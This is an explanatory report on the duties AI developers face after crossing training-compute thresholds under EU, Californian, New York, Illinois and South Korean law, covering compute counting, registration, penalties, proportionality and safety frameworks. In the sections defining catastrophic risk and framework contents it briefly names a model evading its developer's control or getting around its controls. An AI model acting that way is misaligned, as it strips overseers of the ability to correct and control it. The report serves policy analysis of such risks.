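# What AI Developers Must Do After Crossing a Training-Compute Threshold, and Whether the Burden Is Proportionate

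## How a compute threshold creates legal duties

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model's developer takes on extra legal duties. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California, New York and Illinois set it ten times higher, at 10^26, and South Korea reportedly does the same. These laws are meant for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Grok. The American laws concern rare and very large harms, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no human supervises, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Depending on the law and the developer, the duties range from posting a short notice on a website to undergoing a yearly outside audit.

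Compute thresholds are a recent idea in AI regulation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, EU negotiators working on their own rules at about the same time used that figure as a benchmark, and it is still the reference point for most of the state bills.

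### Counting the operations

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, against a very large body of text or other data. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs the data forward through the model, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and hence the usual approximation:

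training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is well over the European threshold and about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. With the same text, a model would need roughly 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the American threshold.

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, not to be confused with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. The legal thresholds apply to the total number of operations, so a faster computer reaches them sooner but does not change how much training that takes. The formula for estimating the total is also only a rough approximation. For "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the parameters used. A developer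 close to the threshold would do better to calculate the total from its own hardware records.

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies. New York and Illinois use the same wording. A company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the American threshold, although neither stage would have done so alone.

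### From the count to a duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever is above it. In one of its examples, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important and get closer attention from the Federal Reserve. A bank does nothing wrong by growing to that size, and provisions other than the threshold specify how it must behave.

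A compute threshold determines which models and developers a law covers, and other provisions then impose the duties. In SB 53, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that was trained using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". These definitions impose no duties themselves. The duties are in later sections of the law, and most apply only after a further event, such as a release or an accident.

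A firm with $40 million in revenue that starts a training run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, because the definition includes the operations a developer intends to use. From then on, it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and it must report certain serious incidents to the state. If it releases the model, it must also publish a short release report giving things like the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. It owes no such report if it keeps the model in-house. A firm with $600 million in revenue that does the same training run has all of these duties, and must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, add summaries of its risk assessments to the release report, and periodically send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of the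 model.

Laws aimed at dangerous models count training operations mostly for convenience. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute when it draws up the budget, before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists, or its effect on the public until people use it. A firm that knows early that a law will apply can prepare. Fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute also exist, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check the figure. However, compute is a poor guide to how a model will spread through the economy, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount that a given ability requires. They conclude that compute works best as an easily applied first filter to pick out developers who may deserve a closer look.

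EU law lets regulators consider more than compute. A model that crosses 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the European AI Office can also designate a model below that threshold. The AI Act lists other factors to weigh, including the size of the data set, results on capability tests and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that the numerical criteria missed. The three American states have no equivalent power to designate models. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

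### The laws and whom they cover

Most of the EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates uses of AI rather than the underlying models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, recruitment and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. General-purpose models have their own rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025. According to CSIS, providers of models trained with about 10^23 operations or more must prepare technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission of the model, evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out detailed measures that providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance. The Code's list of risks is broader than any in the American laws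 and includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the state laws. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a heavier bill, SB 1047. It became operative on 1 January 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). CSIS gives the date as January 2027 and describes the law as reaching only developers above the revenue line, but the statute also places a shorter list of duties on smaller frontier developers. The law's central concept is "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or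 nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois have copied this definition almost word for word.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act on 19 December 2025, and she signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier text with something close to SB 53 and drops the bar on release. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike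 SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the scheme's running costs, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's client alert, singles out the yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, but the safety framework and the audit are not required until 1 January 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate start date for the release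 report, so the report appears to be due from 2027. In that first year, a large developer would have to summarise the assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This may matter little in practice, since California already requires a framework.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to English-language accounts, a decree sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, with further conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect life, safety or basic rights. The operator of a qualifying system must identify, assess and mitigate risks across the system's whole lifecycle, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the science ministry. The emphasis on the lifecycle is the main difference from the American laws, under which several duties apply only at release.

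The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in the US Congress, and Crowell & Moring judged in July 2026 that federal AI legislation was unlikely in the near term.

| Regime | Compute line | Second criterion | In force | Kinds of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | 10^25 | None for the presumption; the AI Office can designate models below the line | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | Notification, evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
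| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers: release report, incident reports, no misleading statements. Large ones: safety framework, risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as California | 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, plus a disclosure statement and a share of running costs for large developers |
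| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Close to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 (as reported) | How advanced the system is and how serious its possible impact (as reported) | 22 January 2026 | Lifecycle risk management, incident monitoring and response, submission of results |

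Few models have crossed the American threshold so far, but the exact number is uncertain. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models, was tracking three above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count is better read as a minimum. It omits Anthropic's Mythos, whose restricted release in April 2026 worried the White House enough that it considered government review of new models. Mythos is more likely missing because outsiders lack a firm estimate of its training compute than because it falls below the threshold. CSIS's inference that the state laws would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI therefore seems too strong. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a law that now covers a handful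 of companies may cover many more without being amended.

Being based elsewhere does little to exempt a developer from the state laws. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and SB 53 has no territorial limit. Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which would include nearly every major developer in the world.

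### Two questions about proportionality

People who call one of these laws proportionate or disproportionate may be comparing the burden of a duty with the danger it addresses or with the developer's resources. Bommasani and colleagues combine the two comparisons, writing in a single sentence that well-designed regulation is commensurate with the risk and leaves organisations with the resources to comply. The findings at the start of SB 53 also include both. One is that care should be "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and another refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

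Whether the risk justifies a duty and whether the developer can afford to comply are separate questions. If thieves copy a dangerous model, the harm is the same whether the developer employed fifty people or fifty thousand, so company size is irrelevant to the first question. It largely determines the answer to the second, because much compliance work, such as writing a framework or preparing for an audit, does not shrink in proportion to the company. A duty can therefore be fully justified by the risk and still be more than a young firm can manage. Conversely, a rich company may train a very large model that turns out to be mediocre, in which case it can easily afford the paperwork but the public gets little safety in return.

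Companies that cross the threshold aren't necessarily large, so they may not all have the means to comply. SB 1047 paired its 10^26 threshold with a compute cost of at least $100 million, which roughly indicates how much money a developer needs. That is a lot for a start-up, but it could raise the money from investors before selling anything. Bommasani and colleagues observe that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may all be relatively small by conventional measures such as head count. xAI trained two of the three models on Epoch's list.

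The usual example of a small developer is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025. Bommasani and colleagues use it to show that small entities can build hugely influential models. It is a weaker example of a small firm crossing a compute threshold, because R1's purported cost of about $6 million is far below the figure SB 1047 associated with 10^26 operations. CSIS adds, however, that the training costs leading up to R1 seem to have been much higher. DeepSeek does more to cast doubt on how closely compute matches risk. Newsom had the same doubt when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so.

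The American states take a developer's resources into account through a $500 million revenue threshold. Every frontier developer has some duties, and those above the threshold have more. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose sales rise sharply can move into the heavier tier the following January without changing its model. It also includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group is in that tier from the start. The EU's presumption has no revenue test, so a start-up and a multinational that both pass 10^25 operations begin with the same duties.

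## Notification, registration, information requests and penalties

A developer's dealings with the European Commission start before its model is complete. Article 52 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. The second trigger exists because, according to a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act), developers reserve computing power long in advance and so can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. If a laboratory approves a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in March and expects to pass 10^25 in June, its two weeks begin in March.

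The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the compute threshold. That mostly means an estimate of the total training compute and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. Article 52 sets no filing fee.

A provider that believes its model poses no systemic risk can argue this in its notification under Article 52. It has to give substantiated reasons why the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the reasons too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its systemic-risk status. The obvious candidate is a very large but mediocre model, whose developer could submit poor results on capability tests if it had them when it notified. A provider that notifies in March about a model it will finish in the autumn has no test results yet, so it can argue only from its plans or from smaller models of the same design. The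 exception therefore probably helps developers less than it seems to when their models cross the threshold without being dangerous.

If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself once it learns of it, and can fine the provider for the omission. A provider whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

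The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until its powers to do so took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have a transitional period (Arab48, 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*), which under the Act runs until August 2027, so two models from the same company can have different deadlines.

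### Registering in New York

New York's registration mostly covers the company and its owners. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the RAISE Act's section on registration, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the developer's name, any other names it trades under, its main address, its New York offices, and three contacts for official inquiries. The statute does not require the statement to include training compute or model capabilities, although the office that runs the scheme may ask for more information.

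Which owners a developer must name depends on whether it is listed on a stock exchange. A privately held developer, or one with a privately held parent, must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A listed developer must name only owners of 50% or more, and many listed companies have none. The state will therefore learn much more about the investors in a private developer than about those in a listed one with the same kind of model.

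A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. A new investor with a 6% stake would presumably count as a material change. A private company that raises money twice a year may have to refile each time, while a listed competitor files every other year. The work is small, but it falls mainly on younger companies.

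The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that, under the department's guidance, these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A developer can agree a different schedule with DIGIT. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The act exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from the state's public records law, but the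 section on registration has no such exemption for the ownership lists.

Large developers also pay for the scheme. The department divides its operating expenses among them "in pro rata shares", a phrase the statute does not explain further. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million for the act, to build computer systems and hire staff. Some of that is a start-up cost, so the yearly bill may be lower. If eight developers split $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.3 million. That is about 0.2% of revenue for a firm earning $600 million and 0.002% for one earning $60 billion. If the department divided the same sum in proportion to revenue, the smaller firm would pay a hundredth as much as the larger one. For companies just above the $500 million line, the choice of formula could affect the total burden more than the paperwork does.

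A developer that fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any fees it owes. A year without filing would cost $365,000. The clause covers any person who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. It presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large developer, since nobody else has to file. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say what action the state would take against firms that do not register. The state could impose the daily penalty, and the attorney general could probably also sue under the act's general penalty clause, which covers any failure to transmit a required document.

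California has no register and charges developers no fee. Large developers must send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments, and any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but crossing 10^26 operations does not by itself require a developer to contact the state. A small company could train a frontier model, keep it in-house and never contact California. Illinois mainly adds a yearly audit. In the EU, every provider above 10^25 operations should notify the Commission, whatever its revenue. This suits a regulator that wants to know which models exist, while New York's register lists the rich companies building them.

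### The AI Office's first information requests

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, used its new powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to Monday 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and he describes the process at first hand. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives Saturday 29 August, which is probably the date of the announcement. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*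 reports that she had also told the news site that the Commission first used the powers "this week", which fits the Monday date.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. In the first, the Commission asked about the safety and security of models, protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor a model once it is on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. In the second, the Commission asked more than 30 companies for a detailed summary of their training data and an account of how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had neither published such a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

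Press reports differ on what the figure of 30 covers. Boursorama gives it for both subjects together, while Arab48 mentions only safety and security measures and adds that Chinese firms were among the recipients. Mondaq's breakdown is more detailed and seems the better guide. If it is right, most recipients had to answer questions about copyright and training data, where the duties apply to general-purpose models well below 10^25 operations, and only some received questions that depend on the higher threshold. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55 of the Act, which sets out the duties specific to those models. The first round of enforcement therefore provides little evidence of how heavily the systemic-risk duties weigh on developers.

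Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that it now expects providers to have checked whether their models qualify, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. The companies in the second set had skipped both the published summary and the informal talks. A small provider could apparently have avoided at least those questions by doing the basic work and responding to the AI Office's earlier outreach.

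Although the documents were titled "Simple request for information", Mondaq treats requests to model providers as legally binding. These requests, made under Article 91, must state their purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 101 of the Act, as adopted, the Commission can also fine a model provider for failing to comply with a request. The rules differ for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises (applications, as opposed to the models underneath). According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about one of these systems may decline to answer, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply.

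On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab48 notes that a request does not itself prove that a company has broken the law. The Commission later asked developers further questions about particular incidents.

### From questions to market restrictions

If a provider's answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this work and may demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including its source code. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on providers' accounts.

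Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to take steps to comply with the Act. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can also request measures to reduce that risk. It can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. etailment describes restriction and recall as measures for extreme cases. The Commission may open a structured dialogue first, and if the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The early steps are fairly light, and most of the burden arrives only if a provider's answers are poor or its model looks dangerous. This adds a form of proportionality that the threshold can't provide, because the Commission can respond to what it learns about a particular model.

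The American state laws have no comparable sequence. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general can sue for money. The version of the act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also provided for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026). The penalty section in force from January omits them, although other state laws may still let the attorney general seek one. The federal FRONTIER Act bill would allow emergency orders, but the states have nothing similar for a model that its developer has properly registered and documented.

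### What a violation can cost

In the EU, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to breaches of the Act's duties, misleading answers, and refusals to give the Commission access to a model. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois has the same maximums. The table shows these maximums for a firm with $600 million in yearly revenue, just inside the American tier for large developers, and for one with $60 billion.

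| Law and violation | Maximum penalty | Share of $600 million | Share of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% (about $18 million) | 3% ($1.8 billion) |
| California, each violation | $1 million | 0.17% | 0.0017% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.17% | 0.0017% |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.5% | 0.005% |
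| New York, no disclosure statement for a full year | $365,000, plus unpaid fees | 0.06% | 0.0006% |

A firm with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every nine minutes. The European maximum would cost it eleven days' revenue. Repeat violations narrow the difference only slightly for a company of that size, because New York would have to prove about 600 separate violations to reach the EU's $1.8 billion. For the $600 million firm, seven violations would be enough to exceed $18 million. The act does not define how to count violations, so a court may have to decide whether a framework with five missing elements is one violation or five.

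New York originally set its maximums ten times higher. According to Counsel Stack, the December 2025 text allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A $30 million penalty would be 0.05% of revenue for the $60 billion firm and 5%, above the EU's maximum, for the $600 million firm, so the reduction mattered more to the smaller firm. The main argument for using a percentage is that a fixed penalty large enough to trouble the richest developers could ruin a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million.

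The EU's maximum fine can weigh more heavily on smaller firms. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed limit of €15 million is higher than 3% of turnover, and it becomes a larger share of revenue as the firm gets smaller. (At $1.20 to the euro, the $600 million firm is at this crossover point.) A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could in theory be fined 37.5% of it. For many other fines under the Act, small companies face the lower of the two limits, but the article on general-purpose models, as adopted, has no such concession. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the provider has made under the Code of Practice. A fine near the maximum for a small firm's first mistake therefore seems unlikely, though the start-up's lawyers would still have to warn it of the possibility.

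The state penalties alone are too small to deter the largest developers. Chip Dispatch also doubts whether $1 million will influence companies with revenues far above the threshold. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably worry more about a public lawsuit alleging that it broke its own safety framework, which customers, investors and other regulators would read. The EU can impose fines large enough for even the richest developers to notice, but it has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

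### Developers below the revenue line

New York's penalty section applies "where a large frontier developer fails" to meet one of the listed duties. Davis Polk, a law firm, also describes the state attorney general's powers as applying to large frontier developers. California's SB 53 has the same limit, and Illinois, which took much of its wording from the other two states, probably does too.

Several of the duties cover more developers than the penalties do. Under the New York State Senate's text of the full act, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, publish a release report and refrain from materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company with $40 million in revenue that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under the act. Members of the public cannot sue either, because the act creates no private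 right of action. Under the EU's rules, the same company could face a fine of up to €15 million, well over a third of its annual revenue.

These duties still have some force. Most companies try to obey the law whether or not a fine is likely, and a start-up that wants to sell to banks or government agencies may have to promise in its contracts that it complies. The act also leaves other laws in place, so a company that misleads investors or customers about its model's safety could face a claim for fraud or deceptive practices. Such claims depend on someone having relied on a false statement, however, so they are a poor substitute for a penalty when the developer has said nothing.

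Sparing small developers from penalties makes sense for the release report. The report is short, the harm from a late or incomplete one is usually slight, and even a $1 million penalty would take 2.5% of revenue from the company with $40 million a year. The case for sparing them is much weaker for incident reports. An incident report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, so cost is a poor excuse for not sending one. The state's interest in learning of a dangerous event does not depend on the developer's revenue. A smaller penalty, scaled to revenue, would keep the duty enforceable without threatening the company's survival.

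Because New York uses the previous year's revenue, the gap is wider for companies that grow quickly. A developer that earns $450 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 will not be subject to the state's penalty section or register until 1 January 2028.

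## Safety frameworks: required content, publication and redaction

The $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws also determines which developers must write a safety framework, a document explaining how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The major developers wrote such documents before any law required them to. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53 but added that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

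California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to post its framework prominently on its website and to comply with it. A company that promised outside testing of every new model and then skipped it could face a penalty of up to $1 million, even though the law did not require the promise. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise promising less, and the law sets no minimum for how strict a framework must be.

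### What a framework must describe

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, three of which concern the steps from testing a model to releasing it. The developer must explain which capabilities could make a model catastrophically dangerous and how it tests for them, which safeguards it applies based on the results, and how it reviews the results and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to help someone with basic biology training make a known pathogen. It would test each new model for that ability, filter biology questions for any model that has it, and explain in its framework how it checks the test results and filters before a release.

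The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. The developer must also explain how it draws on national and international standards and industry best practice. The tenth topic is what prompts the developer to update the framework and how it decides that a modified model is different enough to need a new release report.

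The statute requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, which leaves the required level of detail unclear. A company that rarely uses outside assessors could presumably say so in one sentence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators asked for less information in frameworks than they had in SB 1047, and dropped requirements to disclose testing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California makes as it implements the law. Until the state or a court settles how much detail is required, each developer will largely decide for itself.

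New York's amended act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach closely. OpenAI's *Frontier safety blueprint* calls the three laws "harmonized", and a developer can probably use one document, with small adjustments, in all three states. The New York and Illinois laws should therefore add little to the cost of writing a framework.

### Revising a framework

A large developer in California must review its framework at least once a year and update it where appropriate. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material", but dropping a safeguard would surely qualify, while correcting a job title would not.

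The public may not see a changed framework until after a model has been released under it, because the developer has 30 days to publish the change. Suppose that on 1 June a developer drops its rule that outside experts must test every model for help with biological weapons. On 10 June it releases a model that no outsider has tested. It has until 1 July to publish the new framework, three weeks after the release. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the developer must follow the published version until the new one replaces it, so a court might have to decide whether the June release broke the law. An attentive reader could notice the change earlier, because the release report must state how far outside evaluators were involved.

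The duty to justify changes adds little work and makes it harder for a company to weaken its rules unnoticed. A large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. But it does not have to tell the state when it has broken its own rules.

### The European framework

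Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must tell the regulator more than California requires, but may tell the public less. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for systemic-risk models, calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework. For each of the main risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. California does not require a forecast like this, which would help a regulator plan its work but would also be useful to competitors.

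The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office then gets access to the unredacted text within five business days. A laboratory that approves a large training run in March and notifies the Commission two weeks later must therefore have a framework by about mid-April, even if it doesn't finish the model until the autumn.

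Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, a company must publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. It need not publish a summary if each of its models is at least as safe as a reference model that meets the Code's criteria.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
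|---|---|---|
| Who writes a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Signatories with a systemic-risk model, whatever their revenue |
| Deadline | None stated | Four weeks after notification or two weeks before release, whichever comes first |
| Risk thresholds | The developer's own; tiers optional | Measurable tiers for the main risks |
| Forecast of future capabilities | None | Estimated dates for passing the highest tier reached so far |
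| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if the framework may be failing |
| Who sees the full text | Nobody outside the developer, if it makes redactions | The AI Office, within five business days |
| What the public sees | The framework, minus permitted redactions | A summary, if necessary |

The European review is also more thorough. The company must assess whether the framework is adequate for the models it expects to build in the next 12 months, record any times it failed to follow the framework, and plan how to fix the causes. In California, an outsider who suspects a breach has to work from the published documents.

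A developer writing for the AI Office can be frank about a safeguard that doesn't work well, but researchers and journalists cannot check what it wrote, and the AI Office may not have the staff to do so thoroughly. The experts who led the chapter's drafting called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. A developer writing for the Californian public has an incentive to be vague, because competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers will also read what it writes.

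### Who is responsible inside the company

SB 53 covers internal governance in a single item on its list. The Code of Practice devotes Commitment 8 to it, and requires a company to describe in its framework who is responsible for what. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities:

- *Oversight* means supervising the whole process of managing risk, usually through a committee of the board.
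- *Ownership* means managing the risks day to day. It belongs to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research.
- *Support and monitoring* means helping those executives and checking on them. A chief risk officer might do this, but not someone who also runs research or product development.
- *Assurance* means telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate, typically through a head of internal audit with outside help where appropriate.

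The separation matters most when a release is behind schedule. The head of research then has a strong incentive to conclude that a model is safe enough, while the chief risk officer, who isn't responsible for shipping it, does not. If one person holds both jobs, there is no second check. A company that adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. A company can use other structures, but it would have to show that they work.

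Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a risk officer cannot run serious tests. Measure 8.3 concerns "a healthy risk culture", and its examples include anonymous surveys in which staff report that they feel able to raise concerns.

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how companies should interpret the Code's measures on risk responsibility. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. The report interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read a rule so that it has practical effect, and compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries.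 Companies will probably find the list of priorities for each measure and the detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 most useful.

Commitment 8 is one of the few places where the European rules adjust to the size of the company. In a small or medium-sized firm, or one slightly larger, a single board member may oversee risk, one executive may monitor it, and the board may review the arrangements periodically instead of relying on an internal audit department. A start-up with 60 employees could manage that, but hiring a chief risk officer and a head of audit would be a much larger burden, and they might have little to do in a firm that small. Firms of this size qualify for the relief regardless of how dangerous their models are.

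### What a developer may redact

In California, a developer may redact its published framework or release report when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

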